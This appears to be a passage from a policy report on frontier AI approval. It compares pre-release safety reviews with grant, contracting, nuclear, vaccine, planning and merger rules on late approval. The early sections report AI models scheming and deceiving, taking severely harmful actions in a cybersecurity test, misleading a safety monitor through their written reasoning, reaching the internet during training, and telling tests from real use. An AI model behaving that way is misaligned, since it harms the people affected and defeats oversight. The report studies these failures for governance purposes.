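Reviews sometimes change what a developer releases. Anthropic's May 2025 system card reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version internally or externally. Anthropic released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the underlying problem.

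Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests led it to slow the release of Astra. The tests also led OpenAI to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Some reviews lead to smaller corrections. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together let an attacker take control about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day. Another review improved the argument for a model's safety without changing the model. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report using unpublished material, and expected the company to revise the published version afterwards.

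These cases show that reviewers can find serious problems before release, and in each one the developer chose to act. Companies have little reason to publish advice they rejected, so the cases don't reveal how often developers ignore warnings.

### What reviews have missed

Anthropic's incidents are the clearest recent case of a pre-release review missing a danger. The company acknowledges that its auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once it knew what to look for, it could easily write a test that reconstructed these conditions. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

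Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 test records for past incidents, but overlooked a set that included the January case. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. One of the company's monitoring tools would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. METR's investigators had encountered the same weakness when they used AI to study the Hugging Face attack.

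Reviewers can also examine the model carefully and still overlook how the company uses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for the contractors' chats for eleven months. To discover this, a reviewer would have had to check which safeguards were running and for whom, because another pathogen test on the model would not have revealed it.

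Safety tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in capability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A review that was adequate for last year's models may therefore be too weak for the next ones, even if reviewers get the same amount of time.

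### Test scores and real effects

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked difficult practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. These scores don't show that a novice with such a model could work like an expert.

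Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested something much closer to that conclusion in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, as well as knowing the right answer.

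The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

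The strength of the evidence on Alder depends largely on what the laboratory counted as "real help" in 30 of its 100 pathogen trials. If experts only judged the model's written answers, the figure might greatly overstate what a novice could do. It would be much stronger evidence if novices had carried out harmless stand-in tasks at the bench. But the trial by Hong and colleagues ran over a whole summer, so a 30-day review couldn't include one like it. Officials would have to rely on quicker tests and accept that some of their refusals would be mistaken.

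### When an imperfect review is worth having

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A review catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the rest. It stops

0.80 × 5 = 4 dangerous models and 0.10 × 95 = 9.5, or about 10, harmless ones.

One dangerous model passes the review. About 70% of the developers the authority refuses have a harmless model, so officials would face many justified complaints. Approved models are still less likely to be dangerous than submitted ones, at about 1 in 87 compared with 1 in 20.

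Whether this is a good review depends on the harm a dangerous model would do. Suppose each wrongly stopped developer loses $450 million, as in the 90-day refusal described earlier, and each of the 100 reviews costs $10 million. The total cost is

9.5 × $450 million + 100 × $10 million ≈ $5.3 billion.

The table assumes that every dangerous model does its full harm if released and that the review permanently prevents the harm from the four it stops.

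| Harm from one dangerous model | Harm prevented | Harm from the model that passes | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $400 million | $100 million | $5.3 billion |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | $5.3 billion |
| $5 trillion | $20 trillion | $5 trillion | $5.3 billion |

At $100 million in damage per model, the review costs far more than it saves. It breaks even at about $1.3 billion per model. At $10 billion it is clearly worthwhile, and most people would probably accept the one mistake.

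If each approved dangerous model would cause $5 trillion in harm, the review is well worth its cost but still not good enough. Even if it caught 99% of dangerous models, it would approve an expected 0.05 of them, for an expected harm of $250 billion. Someone who thinks catastrophes on this scale are likely can accept every figure in the example and conclude that nobody should build such models yet, while someone who expects ordinary accidents can use the same figures to argue against any review.

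Suppose the authority made the review stricter, so that it caught 90% of dangerous models but wrongly stopped 20% of harmless ones. On average, it would catch 0.5 more dangerous models, at an extra cost of about $4.3 billion. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do more than about $8.6 billion in harm. The best pass mark for a pathogen test may therefore be much stricter than the best one for a test of minor cyberattacks.

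A pre-release review is less valuable if some models cause harm before release. If 2 of the 5 dangerous models did so during training or internal use, the review could prevent harm from only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 models on average.

Nobody knows the real detection rate, but researchers can estimate it by planting a flaw in a model and asking reviewers to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions failed. Four teams and one planted flaw are far too few to justify a national rule, but the experiment suggests that an authority should decide what its reviewers may see before deciding how many days they get.

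## How procurement and grant rules treat spending before approval

Most procurement and grant rules allow work to start before approval, but determine who bears the cost if approval never comes. For example, a laboratory might rent computers before its grant arrives, or a contractor might hire staff before anyone has signed the contract. These rules therefore differ from a ban on training or releasing a model without permission.

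### American grants and the 90-day allowance

A pre-award cost is money that a grant recipient spends before the award takes effect. CustomsMobile's *§ 200.458*, a copy of the federal rule, sets three conditions for recovering it. The recipient must have spent the money in anticipation of the award and as a direct result of negotiating it. The spending must have been necessary to do the work efficiently and on time. The cost must be one the grant would have covered if the money had been spent after the start date. The agency must also approve the cost in writing.

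A second provision, *§ 200.308 Revision of budget and program plans* in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), says an agency may waive prior approval for spending in the 90 calendar days before the award date. For research grants, the waiver is automatic unless the agency's regulations or the terms of the award provide otherwise. Recipients need the agency's specific approval in advance to spend money more than 90 days before the award date.

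Suppose a laboratory spends $100,000 a day on computing for the 120 days before its award, or $12 million in total. The $9 million spent in the last 90 days falls within the allowance if the agency permits it. The $3 million spent in the first 30 days needs specific approval.

| When the laboratory starts | Spent before the award | Lost if the agency makes the award | Lost if the agency refuses |
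|---|---|---|---|
| On the award date | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 days early, under the allowance | $9 million | $0 | $9 million |
| 120 days early, with approval for the first 30 days | $12 million | $0 | $12 million |
| 120 days early, without that approval | $12 million | $3 million | $12 million |

The table assumes the award is large enough to cover the early spending. The allowance adds no money to the grant, and the recipient must normally charge early costs to the first budget period. If the agency awards only $10 million, the laboratory can't recover all $12 million, and the agency has no duty to make up the difference.

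Approval to spend early therefore means only that the costs will count if the award arrives. If the award is refused, the laboratory bears them itself. A laboratory with an 80% chance of success would expect to lose 0.2 × $9 million = $1.8 million by starting 90 days early. It might accept that risk if it expected a larger loss from waiting, for example because it would give up its place in the queue for a computing cluster.

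The rule is meant to keep the agency free to refuse. If early spending created a claim on the government, an applicant could improve its chances by starting before anyone had judged its proposal. Early spending is allowed because research often has to begin before the paperwork is finished, and the risk of losing the money discourages applicants from abusing the allowance.

Individual agencies apply the allowance in their own rules. The Environmental Protection Agency lets recipients spend at their own risk during the 90 days before an award, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1500.9*. The Education Department also permits early spending unless a statute or another of its regulations prohibits it. Its rule, eCFR's *§ 75.263 Pre-award costs; waiver of approval*, still cites paragraph (d)(1) of the general provision, although the allowance is now in paragraph (g)(1).

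### Contract costs before signature

When an agency buys something instead of funding it, it follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which officials are now rewriting. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) calls the rewrite the most significant transformation of the regulation since its creation more than four decades ago.

The FAR currently exists in two versions. Agencies adopted the new text through temporary deviations, which replace the codified text until formal rulemaking is complete, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) dates the first set of proposed rules to 23 June and the second to 18 September 2026, with a last set expected before the end of the year. The Defense Department told its contracting officers to use the new Part 1 from 1 February 2026, and a second notice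 applied the new Part 16 from 16 March.

The rewrite has changed the numbering more than the substance. The rule on precontract costs is still at 31.205-32 and the rule on letter contracts is still at 16.603, but the rule on ratification has moved from 1.602-3 to 1.405.

Precontract costs are the contractor's version of pre-award costs. Under *31.205-32 Precontract costs*, a company must have incurred them because of the negotiation, in anticipation of the award, and because it had to start early to meet the proposed delivery schedule. The government then treats them as if the company had incurred them after signature. *Part 31—Contract Cost Principles and Procedures* (2025), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Schwabe, shows only small wording changes.

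The contracting rule uses the delivery date, rather than a 90-day window, to limit which costs from before signing can qualify. Suppose an agency wants Alder's developer to adapt the model for its staff and plans to reimburse the company's costs. The work takes 90 days, the parties expect to sign on 1 October, and the agency wants delivery on 1 December. The developer has to start by 2 September, so its September costs can qualify. If delivery were due on 1 February, the developer could wait for the contract and still finish on time, so its September costs would not qualify.

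This matters only if the agency eventually signs the contract. Under a 2005 Transportation Department rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *48 C.F.R. Part 1231—Contract Cost Principles and Procedures*, no department employee could authorise or require a company to incur precontract costs, and the company bore the whole risk if negotiations failed.

A company can reduce one part of its risk through an advance agreement, in which the contracting officer accepts in writing how the government will treat a particular cost. The agreement settles whether the cost will count under a future contract, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be one. It also depends on the officer's authority. In *Is Your Government Settlement Really Final*, the law firm PilieroMazza interprets a federal appeals court ruling in a case involving the engine maker Pratt & Whitney to mean that a contracting officer who exceeds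 their authority, even by mistake, does not bind the government, while the company remains bound.

### Letter contracts

When the government wants work to start before the parties have agreed the terms, it can use a letter contract, a preliminary contract that authorises the company to begin immediately. This resembles the provisional permission described earlier, except that the government has made a binding commitment and so bears much of the loss if the project falls through.

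Officials may use a letter contract only if the government's interests demand an immediate binding commitment and there is no time to negotiate a full contract. The head of the contracting activity must also find in writing that no other kind of contract is suitable. Under Executive Order 14402, which sets out a preference for fixed-price contracts, some letter contracts now also need a justification approved by the head of the agency. The FAR Council, which issues the Federal Acquisition Regulation, asked agencies to update their rules to reflect the order by 15 July 2026.

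Under a letter contract, the government's liability before the final terms are set must not exceed 50% of the estimated cost of the full contract, unless the official who authorised the letter contract approves more in advance. The schedule must provide for setting the final terms within 180 days or before the company completes 40% of the work, whichever comes first. In extreme cases the contracting officer may allow longer.

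Suppose the full contract for adapting Alder would cost an estimated $80 million. The government's liability is initially capped at $40 million. If the developer completes 1% of the work every three days, it reaches 40% on day 120, so the parties must settle the terms by then rather than by day 180. If they can't agree on a price, the developer must keep working. The contracting officer may then set a reasonable price, with the approval of the head of the contracting activity, and the developer can appeal.

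These limits exist because the government's bargaining position weakens as the work proceeds. An agency that depends on a half-finished system can't easily change supplier, and a company that expects to recover its costs has little reason to keep them down. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 77 Defense Department contract actions of this kind in 2007 and found that about 60% had missed the 180-day limit. Provisional permission can easily become long-lasting when the authority also wants the work to continue.

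### The Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes that limit what federal officials may spend or promise, underlies many of these rules. The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. If officials could sign contracts first and ask for the money later, Congress would have to either pay or break the government's commitments, and it would have little control over spending.

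The Act therefore forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has made available. Unless a law allows it, they also may not commit the government to pay before Congress appropriates the money. An agency with $30 million left for AI services can't sign an ordinary contract that obliges it to pay $40 million, even if everyone expects Congress to provide the rest next month. A letter contract likewise must not commit the government to a final contract that exceeds the funds available when the parties sign the letter contract.

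Officials also may not accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or property. The rule is meant to prevent a company from working for nothing and later asking Congress to pay out of fairness. An agency can still accept services that are truly free, and it normally gets the provider to agree in writing not to claim payment later.

An official who breaks the Act can face suspension without pay or dismissal. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although prosecutions are practically unknown. The agency must report each violation to the president and Congress. Because the penalties fall on the official, contracting staff have a strong personal reason not to make promises they can't fund.

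### Ratification and its conditions

Ratification is the closest thing in American contracting to retroactive authorisation. It applies when a government employee makes an agreement without the necessary authority and a company acts on it. An official who has the authority may approve the agreement afterwards, and the company can then be paid.

Suppose a programme manager tells Alder's developer to start analysing an agency's records for $2 million. The manager has no power to sign contracts, so the government owes nothing yet. Under the new text in *FAR Overhaul*, the head of the contracting activity, or a delegate no lower than the chief of the contracting office, may ratify the commitment only if it meets all of these conditions:

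- The government accepted the goods or services, or received a benefit from the work. An agency can't ratify a promise that nobody has acted on.
- The official who ratifies has the power to make such a contract. A second person without authority can't repair the first one's mistake.
- The contract would have been proper if an authorised contracting officer had made it. If the law required competition and the manager simply chose a favourite company, ratification is not available.
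- The contracting officer who reviews the case finds the price fair and reasonable.
- The contracting officer recommends payment, and the agency's lawyers agree.
- Money is available now and was available when the employee made the commitment.

The last condition applies the logic of the Antideficiency Act to past events. If the agency had only $1.5 million available when the manager promised the $2 million, a new appropriation a month later would not satisfy the condition, because the manager had still promised money the agency did not have.

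The codified text in *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* differs slightly from the new text. It lets an agency ratify a commitment if the agency "will obtain" a benefit, while the new text refers only to a benefit already received. It also lets agencies ratify without the lawyers' agreement, and it has a seventh condition, that the ratification must comply with any further limits in the agency's own procedures.

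Both versions discourage agencies from relying on ratification, and the codified text forbids using it in a way that encourages unauthorised commitments. This is why the conditions are so strict. Refusing every late approval would be harsh on companies that did useful work in good faith, but if approval were routine, employees could bypass the contracting office and get their commitments ratified afterwards.

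The Education Department interprets "commitment" broadly. Its rule *3401.602-3*, *Ratification of unauthorized commitments*, covers letters of intent, as well as free services from a company if they appear to come with a promise that a contract may follow. A free trial of an AI model could therefore fall under the rule if an employee hinted that the department would buy the model later.

### Companies that went unpaid

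The Supreme Court established in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority, even if the representative doesn't know it. Farmers in Idaho had insured their wheat with a government corporation after its local agent told them that the whole crop qualified, but published regulations excluded most of it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Court ruled, five to four, that the government did not have to pay.

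*Futures, Inc* (Prouty, 2026) shows how expensive that risk can be. It is a decision of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts. Futures had built a website that helped military reservists find civilian jobs, and ran it as a subcontractor under a Defense Department contract from 2011. The site was soon open to active-duty soldiers as well, though nobody changed the contract. Futures encouraged the expansion because it hoped for a larger contract with the Army.

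Many high-ranking Army officers told Futures they wanted it to have that contract. The Army tried to award it between late 2012 and 2014, but gave up when the government chose a different service. Futures later asked for about $24 million for supporting the site, according to *ASBCA Rejects Contractor's $24 Million Claim for "Gratis" Performance* (Saliman, 2026).

The Board refused. Futures had to prove that both sides intended to make a contract, that one made a clear offer and the other accepted it, that each gave something in exchange, and that an official with contracting authority took part. No contracting officer had awarded anything, and the parties had never settled the essential terms. Saliman points out that the Board also counted Futures' failure to invoice the Army during those years against it. Futures had worked for free in the hope of a contract, so the Army's benefit from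 the work was not enough to prove that one existed.

When someone without authority orders work, the contracting officer's knowledge of the order can matter as much as the benefit to the government. Centre Law Group's *“Cold Take” Alert* describes a claim by Panther, a company that had worked for the National Guard. A Guard representative who had no power to commit the government's money told Panther to begin work for 2014. Panther argued that the Guard had ratified the instruction, but the court disagreed because Panther had not shown that the contracting officer knew of it, although she testified that she had gone along with similar spoken instructions in earlier years.

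In another case, described on LexBlog, an agency kept using a company's software for nine months without proper authority. The contracting officer knew for five of those months and did nothing. The Board treated her office's silence, together with the agency's use of the software, as ratification, and the company recovered the full price of the option period. Late approval therefore doesn't always need a signed document, but a company that relies on silence has to prove what the right official knew.

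### Late approval in the European Union and Britain

EU grant rules start from a stricter principle than the American ones. The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs the Union's own budget and was recast in 2024, forbids retroactive grants. An applicant may still get a grant for a project already under way if it can show why the project had to start before the parties signed the grant agreement. Even then, the grant can't cover costs from before the application, except in special cases set out in the law behind a funding programme or in cases of extreme urgency, such as humanitarian aid. Completed projects are not eligible for grants.

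The American allowance for early spending counts back from the award, while the EU rule counts forward from the application. If the laboratory in the earlier example had applied to the EU 150 days before signature, all 120 days of computing could qualify, provided it showed that it needed to start before signature. If it had applied 60 days before signature, it could recover at most $6 million. Under either system, it would recover none of its early spending if the funder refused.

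The EU's reason is partly financial control and partly that a grant is meant to make something happen. Paying for finished work rewards an applicant for what it already did without help.

That reasoning is even clearer in the EU's rules on state aid, which is national government support that favours particular businesses. A 2014 regulation, due to expire at the end of 2026 unless the European Commission extends or replaces it, exempts many kinds of aid from individual approval. For most of them, the company must apply in writing before work on the project starts. Work counts as started once the company begins construction, places its first binding order for equipment or makes any other commitment that renders the investment irreversible. Buying land, getting permits and paying for feasibility studies don't count.

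Suppose a company plans a data centre and applies for aid on 1 June. If it signed a binding order for chips on 25 May, it has shown that it would go ahead without the aid. The whole project then loses the exemption, and the company could lose aid for years of later spending. By contrast, a grant recipient that starts too soon usually loses reimbursement only for the early costs.

Aid outside the exemption needs the Commission's approval before the national government pays it. In *CELF* (2008), a case about French subsidies to a book exporter, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if the Commission approved aid after it was paid, a national court did not have to order the company to repay it all. But the court did have to order the company to pay interest for the period before approval, to remove the advantage of having had the money early.

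In Britain, *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's guide to handling public funds, lets government departments spend within agreed limits. They need the Treasury's consent for anything above those limits, and for spending that is novel or contentious or could set an expensive precedent. Spending without that consent is irregular, so auditors can report it to Parliament.

The Treasury may consent to spending afterwards if it would have agreed when the department should have asked, and if the department takes steps to avoid spending without consent again. The Treasury therefore can't give the department credit for a project that happened to turn out well. Where an Act of Parliament requires the Treasury's consent, however, spending without it is unlawful, and the Treasury can't cure the breach by consenting later.

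### Permission to use an AI system

A US federal agency can lawfully buy an AI model and still not be allowed to use it. Federal information systems need an authority to operate, which is a senior official's decision that the security risk is acceptable. The contracting officer can't make that decision, because checking that the price is fair and the contract is valid doesn't establish whether an attacker could get into the agency's records.

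The process follows a framework from NIST, the standards institute that also houses CAISI. For Alder, the agency would first rate how much harm a breach could do. It would then choose security controls to match, put them in place and have assessors check that they work. The senior official would read the security plan, the assessors' findings and the list of weaknesses still to fix. The official may authorise the system, authorise it with conditions or a time limit, or refuse.

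A programme called FedRAMP lets agencies reuse each other's security evidence for cloud services, which saves much of the work. Each agency still decides whether to accept the risk, because the same model may handle public documents in one office and medical records in another.

The budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025, requires further checks for some uses of AI. The checks apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency would have to carry them out if it used Alder to decide disability claims, but not if it used Alder to draft press releases. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

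Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the real task and complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the likely effects and who accepts the remaining risk. If the agency can't see the model's code or training data, it can test the model by sending it questions and examining the answers. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and keep suitable human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal, and consider feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing uses comply.

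An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular use, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the budget office. Small, time-limited pilots can also go ahead without the full set of practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, kept these practices and added requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for contracts covering language models.

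The waiver is a form of advance permission, and the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system. That makes it quick, but an officer under pressure to introduce AI may interpret "critical operations" broadly to justify a waiver.

These checks are about a particular use more than the model itself. An office that processes disability claims would care little about Alder's 30 successes in 100 pathogen trials but a great deal about a tendency to misread medical forms. An agency could reject Alder for claims while approving it for press releases.

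Price does not affect whether an agency needs approval. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. An agency that took the offer still needed a security authorisation before putting its own data into the system.

Buying a system and using it need separate approvals, and late approval of one does not cover the other. Suppose an employee without authority buys a subscription to Alder in March, staff start using it in April, and the agency ratifies the purchase in May. The developer is paid, but the agency still has no authority to operate the system. If the security official authorises it in June, staff may use it from then on, but their use in April and May remains unauthorised. If the security official had acted first, the developer still could not have been paid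 until someone with contracting authority ratified the purchase.

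## Whether permission can be given after the fact

Ratification lets an authorised official approve a colleague's improper promise so that a company gets paid. An approval rule for frontier models would raise a harder problem, because training or releasing a model before approval might itself be dangerous. Regulators of nuclear plants, vaccines, buildings and mergers have chosen very different rules for work that begins before approval.

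### Permission to begin part of the work

Nobody may build a nuclear power plant in the United States without a permit, and the review can take years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore offers a "limited work authorization", which lets an applicant drive piles, prepare the ground and lay foundations for the safety-related parts of a plant while the main review continues. The regulation, eCFR's *License required; limited work authorization*, also lets an applicant clear the site, dig, put up fences and buy components made elsewhere without NRC permission.

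The applicant must still ask for permission before it lays foundations. Its request must include a safety analysis of the parts it wants to build, an environmental report, and a plan for restoring the site if the project fails. The NRC can authorise the work only after its staff finish an environmental impact statement and a senior official finds that the work meets the safety requirements.

The regulation is also meant to keep the early work from influencing the final decision. The applicant builds entirely at its own risk, and the NRC cannot consider the money already spent when it decides on the full permit. If the NRC refuses, the applicant has 18 months to finish restoring the site. The newer Part 53 reactor rules, also in eCFR, repeat the clauses on risk and spending.

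The staged approval of Alder's training run described earlier would work in a similar way, with a limited authorisation for the first stage. After a refusal, the developer would have to delete every checkpoint. This would be very hard to confirm because someone could have kept a copy, whereas an inspector can see whether a concrete foundation has been removed.

Vaccine makers usually wait for trial results before paying for large-scale production. In 2020, often with government money, they made and stored Covid-19 vaccines while trials were still running and before regulators had judged them. This was lawful because American law restricts the distribution of an unapproved vaccine more than its manufacture.

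Contracts differed in who bore the risk. Pfizer and BioNTech's $1.95 billion American contract paid only for doses delivered after the FDA authorised the vaccine, so the companies would have borne the loss from a failed trial. The FDA gave emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020, and vaccinations began three days later. The government took more of the risk with AstraZeneca, to which it committed up to $1.2 billion in May 2020. The FDA never authorised that vaccine, and the United States eventually gave doses to other countries.

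In June, months before the main results, the FDA had published its requirement that a vaccine be at least 50% effective. Companies could therefore stockpile doses early, but the spending gave them no argument for a lower standard. An AI authority that allowed early training would likewise need to publish its limit for the pathogen trials before Alder's developer paid for the training.

Under an AI version of the vaccine arrangement, the developer could train Alder at its own risk but could not use it internally or release it until the authority agreed. This would suit pre-training better than reinforcement learning. Vaccine doses have no effect while they are in storage, but a model can take actions during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet during training.

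### Late approval in England and Ireland

In England, someone who builds without planning permission can apply for it afterwards, and the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets the council backdate the permission to the day the work took place. Building without permission is not usually a crime, but ignoring an enforcement notice, which is a council's order to correct the breach, is one.

The council can also refuse and have the building pulled down. A farmer in Surrey hid a mock-Tudor house behind hay bales for four years, hoping the time limit for enforcement would pass. The courts would not let him benefit from hiding it, and he demolished it in 2016.

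Judges are stricter about projects that need an environmental impact assessment. Quinn Glass built and ran a large glass factory in Cheshire without the required permission, and a competitor, Ardagh Glass, went to court. According to the High Court judgment, published by The National Archives, Ardagh argued that late permission would defeat the purpose of assessing environmental effects before work starts, and that the councils had to issue a stop notice. The councils and Quinn replied that late permission could be lawful.

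The High Court judge in the Ardagh Glass case thought that a factory could be given permission after it was built, in exceptional circumstances, if the authority made sure that the company gained no improper advantage from building first. In *R (Ardagh Glass Ltd) v Cheshire West Council* (2010), the Court of Appeal applied an earlier EU ruling against Ireland and left a later hearing to decide whether any permission for the factory was lawful.

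The EU ruling concerned the Derrybrien wind farm in County Galway. Irish authorities had approved it from 1998 onwards without the full environmental assessment that EU law required. In October 2003 a mass of peat slid from the building site and polluted a river, killing about 50,000 fish, according to the European Commission. The developer resumed work in 2004 without a new assessment.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice also examined Ireland's general system of "retention permission", which gave late approval the same effect as permission granted in advance. Ireland argued that some projects will inevitably start before they are approved, and that removing them can be disproportionate or do more environmental damage than leaving them in place.

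The Court accepted that a country may sometimes legalize an unlawful project, but only in exceptional cases and without helping developers get around the rules. Irish authorities commonly granted retention permission, even when there were no exceptional circumstances. The Court thought this could encourage developers not to check whether they needed an assessment. The practice also weakened enforcement, because officials might not act against a project if the developer applied for retention permission before enforcement proceedings began.

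In 2010 the government told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, that it would abolish retention permission for projects needing an environmental assessment, except in exceptional circumstances. But Derrybrien still had no proper assessment, and in 2019 the Court ordered Ireland to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 for each further day of delay.

Its press release, *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties* (2019), explains that the late assessment had to cover the wind farm's effects since its completion as well as its future ones. The original consents had become final under Irish law, but Ireland could not use that as a defence. Officials could still amend or withdraw those consents as a result of the assessment.

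The daily penalty ended on 4 February 2022, when the planning board refused late consent, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm*. Ireland had already paid €15.98 million, according to figures given to the Oireachtas (2022), and a final payment of €1.245 million brought the total to about €17.2 million. The public bore this cost because the state paid the penalty and also controlled the wind farm's operator.

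Derrybrien is a useful warning for AI regulators because the authority did refuse permission, but only after the wind farm had been running for about 16 years. A frontier model could be obsolete within a year. If the developer can keep using the model during a late review, a refusal may come after the developer has earned most of what it hoped to earn.

### Mergers completed too soon

Under a third approach, used in EU merger law, later approval does not excuse going ahead too early. Companies planning a large merger must notify the European Commission, and the buyer may not take control of the target until the Commission approves. A buyer that can't wait may ask for an exemption from this rule, but it has to ask before taking control.

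Altice, a telecoms group, agreed in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal. The Commission approved the deal the following April, on condition that Altice sell its existing Portuguese businesses. It later found that Altice had begun to influence PT Portugal's decisions before getting approval. In 2018 it fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for breaking the standstill. The maximum fine for such violations is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Court Upholds Altice Gun-Jumping Fine*.

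A court made a small cut of €6.22 million to Altice's fine because the company had told the Commission about the purchase before signing and immediately afterwards, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter*. In November 2023 the Court of Justice cut the notification fine further because the Commission had not properly explained its reasons, according to LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023). Altice still owed about €115 million for starting early on a merger that the Commission had allowed.

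An AI authority could use the same separation, approving a model only from the date of its decision and still fining the developer for starting early. A model that passes its tests would not have to be destroyed, and the early training would remain unlawful.

### AI models that already exist

New laws also have to deal with models that developers trained before any rule applied, and they usually do this with a transitional exemption. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the 2027 deadline in place.

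The deadline depends on when the developer put the model on the EU market, not on when it trained it. If Alder's developer had finished training in June 2025 and released the model there in July, it would have had two years to comply. With a September release, the duties would have applied immediately. Under European Commission guidelines, developers with the later deadline also don't have to retrain their models to correct past steps where that is impossible.

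The Act treats other existing systems differently, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out:

- A high-risk AI system already on the market when its rules begin to apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.
- A system that generates images, audio, video or text, and was on the market before 2 August 2026, had until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty to mark its output as artificial.

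Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a company that lawfully marketed one unit of a high-risk system in time can rely on the exemption for units of the same type and model sold later. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the four-month delay for generated content does not extend to other transparency duties, such as those on users of systems that make deepfakes. Companies don't have to label content they published before the duty applied, according to the business federation FEDIL.

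A fixed deadline is easy to apply, but it leaves older models under lighter rules for up to two years. An exemption that ends with a design change can encourage a company not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer. Many frontier models would soon lose such an exemption if retraining counted as a design change, because developers update them so often. The EU requires no permission to train or release these models, so its exemptions only postpone other duties.

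The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be much harder on existing models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that, during the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations, nor deploy one they had not yet released. The consequences for Alder would depend on its stage when the law took effect:

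| Alder's stage on that day | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| 20 days into its 35-day run | The developer must stop, with about $48 million of computing spent |
| Trained but not released | The developer must wait to deploy it |
| Already released | The developer may keep offering it, but may not change it |

The last row creates a safety problem because developers often fix a dangerous flaw by retraining the model, which the pause would apparently forbid. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence is supposed to supervise such repairs, but it would still be hiring staff during the pause, so the repairs might be slow to begin. An explicit exception for safety fixes would solve most of this problem.

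The permanent ban could still force the removal of a released model that the pause did not affect. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the ban covers possession of a system with any listed trait. The US Constitution bars Congress from punishing training that was lawful at the time, but keeping the weights after the law took effect would be a new act. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar mentions no grace period in which a developer could alter or delete such a model.

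### Reasons to allow late approval

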